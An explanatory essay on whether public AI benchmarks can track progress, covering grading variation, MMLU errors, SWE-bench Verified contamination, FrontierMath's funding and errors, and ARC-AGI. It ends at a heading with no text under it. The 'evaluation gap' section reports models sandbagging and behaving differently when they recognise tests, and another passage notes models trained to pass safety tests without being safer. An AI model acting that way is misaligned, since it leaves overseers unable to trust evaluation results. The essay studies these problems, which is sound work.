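# Can shared public evaluations track progress toward advanced AI?

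## What public AI evaluations are and what tracking progress would mean

An evaluation is any procedure that tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice exams, while others require the model to repair a faulty program or break into a simulated computer network. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and universities, non-profit groups and government institutes run their own tests. An evaluation is public when at least part of it is open to everyone, usually the results and sometimes the questions.

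People use the scores for more than choosing a product. Researchers draw trend lines through them to judge how fast AI is approaching general intelligence (a term with several rival definitions). Safety teams check them for signs of dangerous abilities, and companies and governments consult them before deciding whether to release a model. To judge how well the scores support these uses, we first need to know what a score is.

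### What goes into a score

A benchmark score depends on the model, the set of tasks, the software around the model, the computing budget and the grading rule. The software includes the prompt, the text that gives the model its task. For models that act as agents, it also includes a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. The computing budget covers how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets and how powerful a machine it works on.

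The grading rule alone can make a large difference to a model's score. For example, users of a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed that LLaMA-65B scored far lower there than in its developers' own paper, although both scores came from the same exam, MMLU. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* recounts how the company then ran several models through three versions of the grading code, with the same questions and only slightly different prompts.

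| How the code graded an answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the letters A to D does the model rate most probable? | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| Does the model write the correct letter? | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| Which full answer text does the model rate most probable? | 48.8% | 52.7% |

Fifteen points vanished, and the two models changed places. The volunteers who maintained the third version later rewrote it to match the first.

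The other ingredients also affect scores. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmarks, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing only the scaffold on the coding test SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, with the same model, scaffold and tasks but different amounts of memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher at the most generous setting than at the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, the model could install large software packages and find solutions by brute force, which in effect made it a different test. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead under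 3 points unless the set-ups match.

None of this makes scores arbitrary. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for one model and got averages between 74% and 80%. With so few questions, the standard error of a single run is about 3 points, so chance could explain the spread. A separate comparison by Epoch AI found that most developers' own GPQA scores agree closely with independent runs. One exception is a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic announced 65% in October 2024, while Epoch AI's average over 16 runs was 55%. The larger worry is with agents, because their evaluations have more components that can vary.

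Some of the variation comes from elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, multiple attempts and computing budget. Google's Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% on MMLU with the usual prompt, which contains five solved examples, and 90.04% with a more elaborate method in which the model reasoned before answering. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) points out that Google compared the higher figure with a GPT-4 score from the usual prompt. A high score after thorough elicitation is good evidence of an ability, but a model that scores low after little elicitation may still have it.

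### Four things that can be public

"Shared" can refer to the questions, the method, the scores or the model tested, and an evaluation can be open in one of these respects and not in others. For example, the questions and score were public for GPT-4's MMLU result of 86.4%, but the method was public only in outline, and the model was an internal snapshot that outsiders could not use. Mai and Liang, at Stanford, ran a public version of GPT-4 with standard prompts and got 82.4%. They also published every prompt and answer, which few developers had done.

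Openness has drawbacks, which depend on what is made public. Publishing test questions risks contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, discloses that parts of BIG-bench, a large public benchmark, were accidentally included in the training data, and OpenAI left that benchmark out of its results. The usual remedy is a held-out test, which developers never see and so cannot train on. But outsiders cannot check secret questions for mistakes and must trust whoever holds them.

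The model tested is often the least public of the four items. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they sell. A trend line based on released models therefore lags behind the most capable systems, and only the companies know by how much.

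### MMLU: the life of a test

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is now mainly of historical interest, and it went through most of what can happen to a benchmark. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Students had gathered the questions from practice exams and other free online sources. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the team estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, partly by educated guess. Models had beaten earlier language tests within about a year, but the team thought this one was likely to be an "enduring and informative goalpost".

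GPT-3 scored 43.9% with five solved examples in the prompt and about 37.7% with none. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained specifically to answer questions, did better at the time, with 48.9%. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. Later gains were smaller. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, after which AI companies stopped reporting scores on the test.

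The limit lay in the exam, though someone who had only that curve might have concluded that AI progress had stalled. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts rechecked 5,700 of the questions. From their work, the team estimated that 6.49% of the whole set contains errors: a wrong answer key, two correct options, no correct option, or a reference to an equation that the question does not include. In the virology sample, the figure was 57%. A model that knew everything would thus score near 93% on the whole set. Lucky guesses on the faulty questions would add a point or two, and a model that had memorised the faulty key could score higher still. Gema and colleagues found a hint of such memorising in law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones.

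The errors also distorted comparisons between models scoring well below the ceiling. Llama 3.1 (405B) trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 57% to 60% on all the virology questions, but led by 93% to 91% on those without errors.

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this loss of sensitivity with a toy model, in which a score of 50% on a hard mathematics test fixes a system's general ability to within 0.75 points on a common scale, while a score of 95% fixes it only to within 4. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* cites saturation, along with signs of contamination, as the reason for replacing the tests on its ranking. A saturated test still establishes a minimum level of ability. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who heads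 its benchmarking team, argues that even a test that models solve on the day of its release is useful, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a definite fact.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure both broad knowledge and problem-solving ability, and their results showed that a model can have knowledge without being able to apply it. GPT-3 could list the order of operations in arithmetic but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. A multiple-choice exam rewards knowing a rule more readily than applying it, and a model can sometimes find the right option by a shortcut that would be useless outside the exam.

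### Measuring, warning and steering

Tracking progress can mean three different jobs. One is measuring a trajectory: how far AI has come, and at what rate. For this a test needs comparable scores over several years and a scale that does not run out. MMLU managed it from 2020 to about 2023. Later yardsticks try to last longer:

- A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.
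- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.
- Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Lower is better.

Early warning is harder, because an evaluation has to give a signal before the ability appears. MMLU would have done this badly. The three smaller versions of GPT-3, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, which is about chance. The version with 175 billion scored 43.9%, and testing only the smaller three would have given no sign of that improvement. Other measures change more smoothly. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on part of HumanEval, a coding test, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

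The idea of evaluation as an early warning comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper addresses harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It proposes that before training a frontier model, a developer test weaker models, both earlier ones and experimental ones built in preparation, to try to forecast the new model's capabilities. The developer would repeat the tests at intervals during training. If the results were worrying, it should delay or pause the run, change the training method or settle for a smaller model. The results would also inform decisions about release, security and what to tell outsiders.

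For this to work, the tests must span a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers can see a model approaching the danger level before it gets there. An early-warning threshold is a test result set below that level to leave time to act. Companies now want such thresholds for abilities such as AI R&D acceleration, which means speeding up AI research by using AI to do it.

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their scheme. Some abilities appear only at large scale, as GPT-3's did on MMLU. Others go unnoticed in a finished model. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step greatly improved its answers. Publishing results also carries risks. News that a model can do something dangerous could encourage others to build weapons with it, and a rival who sees strong results may cut safety work to catch up. The case for secrecy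 is therefore strongest for the tests that matter most for warning.

The third job, steering decisions, requires someone to tie a result to an action. Precision helps less than one might expect. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explain that the companies could neither prove the danger nor rule it out. The inconclusive tests still changed what the companies did. MMLU scores were given to a tenth of a percent, but there was no score at which anyone was supposed to stop.

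Tying actions to scores raises the problem known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good measure once people are rewarded for changing it. Shevlane and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. A developer that trains a model to pass a safety test may get a model that passes without being any safer. Even without such training, discarding every model that fails tends to favour models that only look safe. A test therefore needs more protection from manipulation by developers as more decisions depend on its results.

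### The evaluation gap

Results from tests before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap." Scores often overstate usefulness because real work is messier than test tasks, and they can also understate danger. In one study in the survey, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed.

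Models' own behavior can add to the gap. In experiments, some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which is called sandbagging. Models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, has become more common. It is a particular problem for early warning because reassuring results are the ones that most need to be correct.

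### Four questions to ask of any evaluation

The same four questions apply to SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned in 2026, and to OpenAI's November 2026 proposal to set limits on AI development using one shared number.

1. **Does the score measure what people claim it measures?** Contamination, weak elicitation and faulty questions can all break the link, and so can a sound test of the wrong thing.
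2. **Did it warn in time?** The clock starts when any model first has the ability, including a model that only its developer can use.
3. **Did a decision follow?** Someone must have delayed, restricted or changed something because of the result. A mention in a release announcement does not count.
4. **Who controlled the questions, the models and the results?** A developer that chooses which version to test, how to run it and which scores to publish keeps most of the control, even if the questions are free for anyone to download.

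## SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath: open and secret test questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that anyone can download, along with the answers. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems, only twelve of which are public. Both appeared in the second half of 2024, and the best models had largely saturated them by September 2026. SWE-bench Verified leaked into training data. FrontierMath contained many errors that few people could notice because most of its problems were secret, and OpenAI, which funded it, could read most of the answers.

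### How a software fix becomes a test

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, draws on 12 open-source Python projects hosted on GitHub, where users report bugs (in "issues") and programmers propose changes (in "pull requests"). A project's maintainers merge the changes they accept into its code. Pull requests often include unit tests, small programs that check whether the changed code behaves as it should. A benchmark task needs only a bug report, a fix and some tests, and GitHub holds years' worth of them. According to Willison (2026), *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, the original set has 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from the web framework Django.

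OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change. It passes the task only if that change passes every test that failed on the old code and doesn't break anything that worked before. The model can't see the tests while it works, but they are on the open internet with the rest of the project.

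Many of the original tasks were unfair. Some descriptions were too vague, some tests rejected good fixes, and some failed on certain machines. In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500 as the "Verified" set.

GPT-4o solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified when the benchmark launched in August 2024. A year later the record was 74.9%, but over the next six months it rose only to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether limits in the models or flaws in the test had caused the slowdown.

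### The audit of February 2026

OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests require some detail that the description never mentions. One of these comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted the diagrams that Pylint draws to include type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name crashes at once. In another 26 problems, the tests cover behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, a pull request in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three even though the benchmark's description covers only one. The remaining seven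 problems had other defects.

OpenAI picked problems that models tended to fail, and the 82 faulty ones make up 16.4% of the full set, so these findings don't show that most of the benchmark is broken. The faulty problems put a rough ceiling on honest scores. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would get 83.6%, barely above the record at the time, so bad grading could explain much of the slowdown. Newer models have passed 90%, which requires passing at least 32 of the 82 faulty problems.

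A model can pass such tests by guessing what they require or by having seen the answer. OpenAI first suspected that GPT-5.2 had seen answers when it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. One of these tasks, from Django, depends on a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, and that the hidden tests would check for it.

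OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had access to the official fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details that the other model could have gotten only from training. One judge model rated how much each model revealed, and another checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 had not supplied the answer itself. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and fix, including the line numbers, from the task's ID alone.

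This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but much weaker evidence of how far their scores are inflated. OpenAI published a few striking examples but no count of the tasks each model could recite. A model that recites a fix under questioning also may not use it in a test, though the `edit_only` case suggests that models do use such knowledge.

The grading also errs in the models' favour. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, had maintainers review AI-written changes that had passed the tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after adjusting for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. Unlike human programmers, the agents could not revise their work after criticism, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on their ability.

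These faults also matter for early warning. OpenAI tracks autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for handling dangerous abilities. When bad tests flatten scores, progress looks slower than it is. OpenAI's decision after the audit covered only the benchmark. The company stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same.

### Replacements for the coding test

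OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for the time being. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public subset, a held-out subset and a private subset built from start-up companies' code. The benchmark's open-source code carries licences such as the GPL, which put conditions on reuse, and Scale Labs expects them to deter AI companies from training on it. At launch, top models scored around 23% on the public subset, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The licences seem to have helped only in part. OpenAI found leaked tasks in SWE-bench Pro too, though fewer than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

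Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, went further and changed what the test rewards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who each spent more than 40 hours per task. The maintainers listed reasons they would reject a change. A solution with any of these "blockers" scores zero, and the rest earn points for quality.

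One task shows how this differs from running unit tests. The maintainer wanted every warning in a program to go through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The output is the same today, but if someone later changed where the function sends its text, the first line would be separated from the rest, so the solution fails. To avoid the `get_annotation` problem, the graders use a language model that adapts the tests to the names each solution uses. This makes the grading fairer to unusual solutions, but it also makes the grading depend on another fallible model.

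Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on October 27, draws its tasks from 55% more projects than version 1.1 and has 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The new version separates models better, with the eight that Cognition compares spread over 28 points instead of 11.

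Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent leaks, so outsiders must trust much of what it reports. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in grading accuracy, but they describe the figure in two ways. In one place it refers to wrong solutions that the graders accepted, compared with SWE-bench Pro, and in another to all grading errors, compared with "other leading benchmarks". Nobody can determine which is right without the tasks. Epoch AI's verdicts on benchmarks illustrate the difference between open and secret tests. It labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", a verdict that required a review of the tasks, and labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

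### FrontierMath and the money behind it

Epoch AI built FrontierMath to be secret from the start. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes a base set, Tiers 1 to 3, that ranges from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and a later Tier 4 of research-level problems.

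Every problem has an answer that a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. Grading is quick and needs no human judgment. It covers only the answer, so a model that finds the right number by numerical experiment gets the same credit as one that could prove the result.

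In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, up from about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI had published the first version of its paper on the benchmark a month before, without mentioning any funding from OpenAI.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems of the base set, owned them, and had access to both the problems and the solutions. The contract required Epoch AI to get permission before naming OpenAI in public. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November launch but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. It then named OpenAI in the paper but still did not explain who owned the problems or who could read them. These details became public in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention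 to the matter. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known them either. Epoch AI conceded that the contract did not excuse this, because it had allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI disclosed that it had only a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept the agreement, a developer can get an advantage from test questions without training on them, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model.

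Epoch AI began setting aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. It also promised to tell contributors and the public from the outset about sponsors and data access. OpenAI kept ownership of the commissioned problems, and Epoch AI still needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else.

It is unclear whether this access inflated OpenAI's scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who believed that OpenAI's figure for o3 was accurate but would not vouch for it before a test on the held-out problems. For o3-mini, a smaller model, Epoch AI measured 11%, while OpenAI had announced one score of about 10% and another above 25%. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a member of Epoch AI's staff listed more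 computing power, tools, scaffolding and majority voting as possible reasons for the higher score, but did not know which applied. The higher score looks more like a result of elicitation than of cheating, but the public could not tell which it was.

Better evidence came from Tier 4 in October 2025. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems at that level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro had solved eight of the 48, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%). The numbers are tiny, but if OpenAI had trained on the problems it had access to, one would expect the model to have solved a larger share of those.

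People also read too much into the 25.2% itself. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* points out that the best-known predictions about the benchmark, such as that it would "resist AIs for several years at least", were only about the hardest quarter of the problems. The whole benchmark lasted less than two years.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
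| December 2024 | o3 | 25.2% | – | OpenAI |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 11% | – | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 10% | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 98% | OpenAI |

The Deep Think results come from Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, and the last line comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, so a score of 98% means the model solved all but one. FrontierMath lasted about 22 months and SWE-bench Verified about 18, so secrecy did little to extend the benchmark's life. But it did keep the scores meaningful, because a model that cannot have seen a problem has to solve it rather than recall the answer.

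### Errors in the secret problems

Errors in the problems also made the scores less meaningful, and they were found only after a year and a half. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on the page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was 42%. In the version released on June 12, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12.

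That share is more than six times the estimate for MMLU. FrontierMath is far harder, so it was bound to contain more mistakes, but the number of people who can look for them also matters. MMLU's critics could recheck it without anyone's permission. Nearly all of FrontierMath's answers were visible only to Epoch AI, OpenAI and the people who had worked on the problems.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcement, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same. Earlier comparisons between models were therefore fairly safe, but the scores had understated how far AI had come. Epoch AI's *AI in math* records that by October 2025 models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once, and that Epoch AI estimated less than 70% were within reach of the models of the day.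 That estimate may have been too low, since some problems probably seemed out of reach only because the answer key was wrong.

### What the remedies cost

Test designers have tried several ways to get the benefits of secret questions while requiring less trust, or the benefits of open questions without the leaks. The simplest is to write fresh questions, since a model can't have memorised a problem written after its training ended. But good questions take a long time to write. Maintainers spent about 6,000 hours on the first 150 FrontierCode tasks, at 40 hours each. Grading can also be expensive. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a contest with newly written problems that required full proofs. The organisers paid experts to spend two days at Harvard reading the work of just four AI systems.

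New questions also interrupt the trend line. The same model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 47.5% on FrontierCode 1.1 and 26.3% on version 2.0, so scores from the two versions can't be compared directly. To compare this year's models with last year's, evaluators have to run the old models on the new questions or the new models on the old ones.

A cheaper method is to publish most of a test and keep the rest secret. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR in which models rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code, works this way. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that the developers released 22 of the 25 target programs and withheld the other three. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, also has private test sets. Outsiders can check the public part for errors. If a model does much better on the public part than on the secret part, it has probably seen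 the public questions before.

Sealed subsets tend to be small, which makes their scores less reliable. If a model can solve 25% of problems of a certain kind, its score on 300 of them will typically be off by 2.5 percentage points through luck alone (one standard error). On 50 problems the error is 6 points, and on 20 it is almost 10. FrontierMath's 50 held-out problems could have exposed gross cheating but not a modest advantage, and three programs can show very little. Sealed questions also become less secure with use. OpenAI receives the questions in FrontierMath's held-out set but not the solutions, and a company that badly wanted the answers could pay mathematicians to find them.

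The dispute over o3 led many people to want a neutral custodian, an organisation that holds the questions, runs the tests and has no stake in the outcome. Epoch AI is about as close to this as the field has come, but AI companies have funded some of its work. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Google commissioned the study of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, although Epoch AI kept editorial control. For its newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI took a grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences and is the sole owner. It also sells access to the programs that check the answers, on equal terms to anyone, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* lists OpenAI as the only buyer so far. Mathematicians' fees are the main expense, and AI companies have the most money and the strongest reason to pay. Public funding would reduce this dependence, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has paid for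 some of Epoch AI's evaluation work.

A custodian with no conflict of interest is less likely to show favouritism but can still make mistakes, as the 42% shows. One precaution is to have independent experts check the problems under a promise of confidentiality. Each additional reader could leak the problems, but that risk seems small compared with a year and a half of wrong answer keys.

Unsolved problems avoid much of this because they have no known answer to leak or get wrong, so the questions can be completely public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced a set of 14 such problems in January 2026 and has since expanded it to 50. Nobody knows how to solve them, but a computer can check a proposed solution. One asks for a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry. Candidates are quick to check, but every known method had failed to find one that works.

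The drawback is that the result is hardly a score. Once someone solves a problem, the solution is published and Epoch AI retires the problem, so two models released six months apart face different tests. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that the group therefore reports no percentages for individual models. It also estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that the checking program could accept, which makes failure hard to interpret. The programs can be faulty too. Epoch AI withdrew two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs would not reliably recognise a correct solution. The problems also favour mathematics that produces a concrete object over mathematics that builds a theory, which may suit AI.

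Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a variant that does produce percentages. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected 68 important open problems posed by Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, and must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the four other models solved none. For now, leaked answers can't explain those two solutions, so they help support the 98% score on Tier 4. A model that can settle open questions can plausibly do hard exercises.

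The gap between 98% and 3% also shows how much a figure for "mathematical ability" depends on the choice of problems and the budget. With more money and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems, but this cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. The requirement to write proofs in Lean adds further work. For an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model had resolved, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines. Four of the five models scored zero, so the test can't rank them any better than a saturated test could.

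Epoch AI also has to decide who gets credit for each solution. In August 2026 it credited the polynomial of degree 23 to humans, because the discoverers could not clearly separate their own reasoning from the AI's. A month later it added a "human + AI" category for such cases and relabelled several of the problems.

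## ARC-AGI: tests built to measure general intelligence

SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath test skills that AI companies train into their models. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a test of practised skill can't measure intelligence, however hard the questions are. Intelligence can produce skill, but so can engineers who build the necessary knowledge into a system or give it so much practice that it rarely meets anything new. For example, a chess program that beats every human may be unable to learn draughts.

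Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, his formula divides how far a task is from what the system has already encountered by the sum of the system's built-in knowledge and the experience it needed, then averages the result over a stated range of tasks. By this measure, someone who learns a card game in three hands is more intelligent than a program that needs three million hands to play equally well.

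*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion reduces to it. The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody knows how to count the relevant experience of a language model trained on much of the internet. To get around this, Chollet wrote puzzles so unfamiliar that earlier practice should hardly help. He called the collection ARC, and it is now known as ARC-AGI-1.

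### How an ARC puzzle works

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the puzzle format. Each puzzle consists of coloured grids, at most 30 cells by 30, with ten possible colours. The solver sees two to six pairs of "before" and "after" grids and has to work out the rule that connects them, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that objects fall as if under gravity, or that everything except the largest shape vanishes.

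Here is a small invented puzzle of the second kind, with B for blue, R for red and G for green:

```
Example 1                    Example 2
before       after           before       after
. B B . .    . B B . .       . B . . .    . . . . .
. B . . R    . B . . .       . . . . R    . . . . R
. . . . .    . . . . .       . . . R R    . . . R R
G G . . .    . . . . .       G G . . R    . . . . R
```

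At least three rules fit the first example: keep the blue shape, keep the highest shape, or keep the largest shape. The second example eliminates the first two, because the blue square is at the top and still disappears. Suppose the test grid contains a red square, a blue pair and a green shape of five squares. The right answer is the same grid with only the green shape left. A person needs no schooling to solve this, just basic ideas like touching squares forming an object and objects having sizes. But the rule is new, and the test-taker has to learn it from only two examples.

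### The first two versions

Language models did badly on ARC for years while they mastered other tests. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3-preview scored over 75% on ARC-AGI-1, which The Decoder calls a major turning point. o3 was a new type of model that reasons at length before answering. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, says the benchmark pinpointed the arrival of these models. That seems fair, since scores had stayed low as models grew larger and rose when the method changed.

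But later results made it much less clear what a high score on ARC-AGI-1 means. Cognizant trained a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. Training the model and solving the puzzles took a little over four hours in total on one chip. An even smaller model, with about 7 million parameters, got about 45%, according to ARC Prize, and neither model can write a sentence. Cognizant's engineers had built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into their model and made more training puzzles by altering the existing ones. In Chollet's terms, they gained skill through built-in knowledge and practice, which he had designed ARC to prevent.

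ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but uses puzzles chosen to resist memorisation and brute force. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people without special training can solve them. Among the small specialised models, the 7-million-parameter model scored 8% and Cognizant's scored 17%, low scores that showed how narrow their ability was. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at about $0.20 per puzzle.

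Commercial models soon did better, at widely varying prices. In December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and a system the company Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5.6 Sol also passed 90% on both tests, at a cost Alberto calls negligible in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. On December 4 ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% in its 2026 competition. According to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model Initiative won with 91.25%. The press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* states that her system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

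More computing power at test time explains part of this rise, but not all of it, because the price of a given score fell so fast. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. At the extreme, Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that has no neural network and costs $0.000035 per puzzle. An accuracy score alone is therefore a poor measure of intelligence in Chollet's sense.

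Targeted training is the other possible explanation. ARC Prize's test software presents the grids as numbers and never mentions colours, yet *ARC Prize 2025* describes a model that used the correct ARC colours in its reasoning. It had evidently seen ARC material in training. That doesn't mean it had seen the secret puzzles, and Chen's entry could not have looked them up. But a model that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles has experience with this kind of task. The score doesn't adjust for that experience, although Chollet's formula divides by it.

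### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

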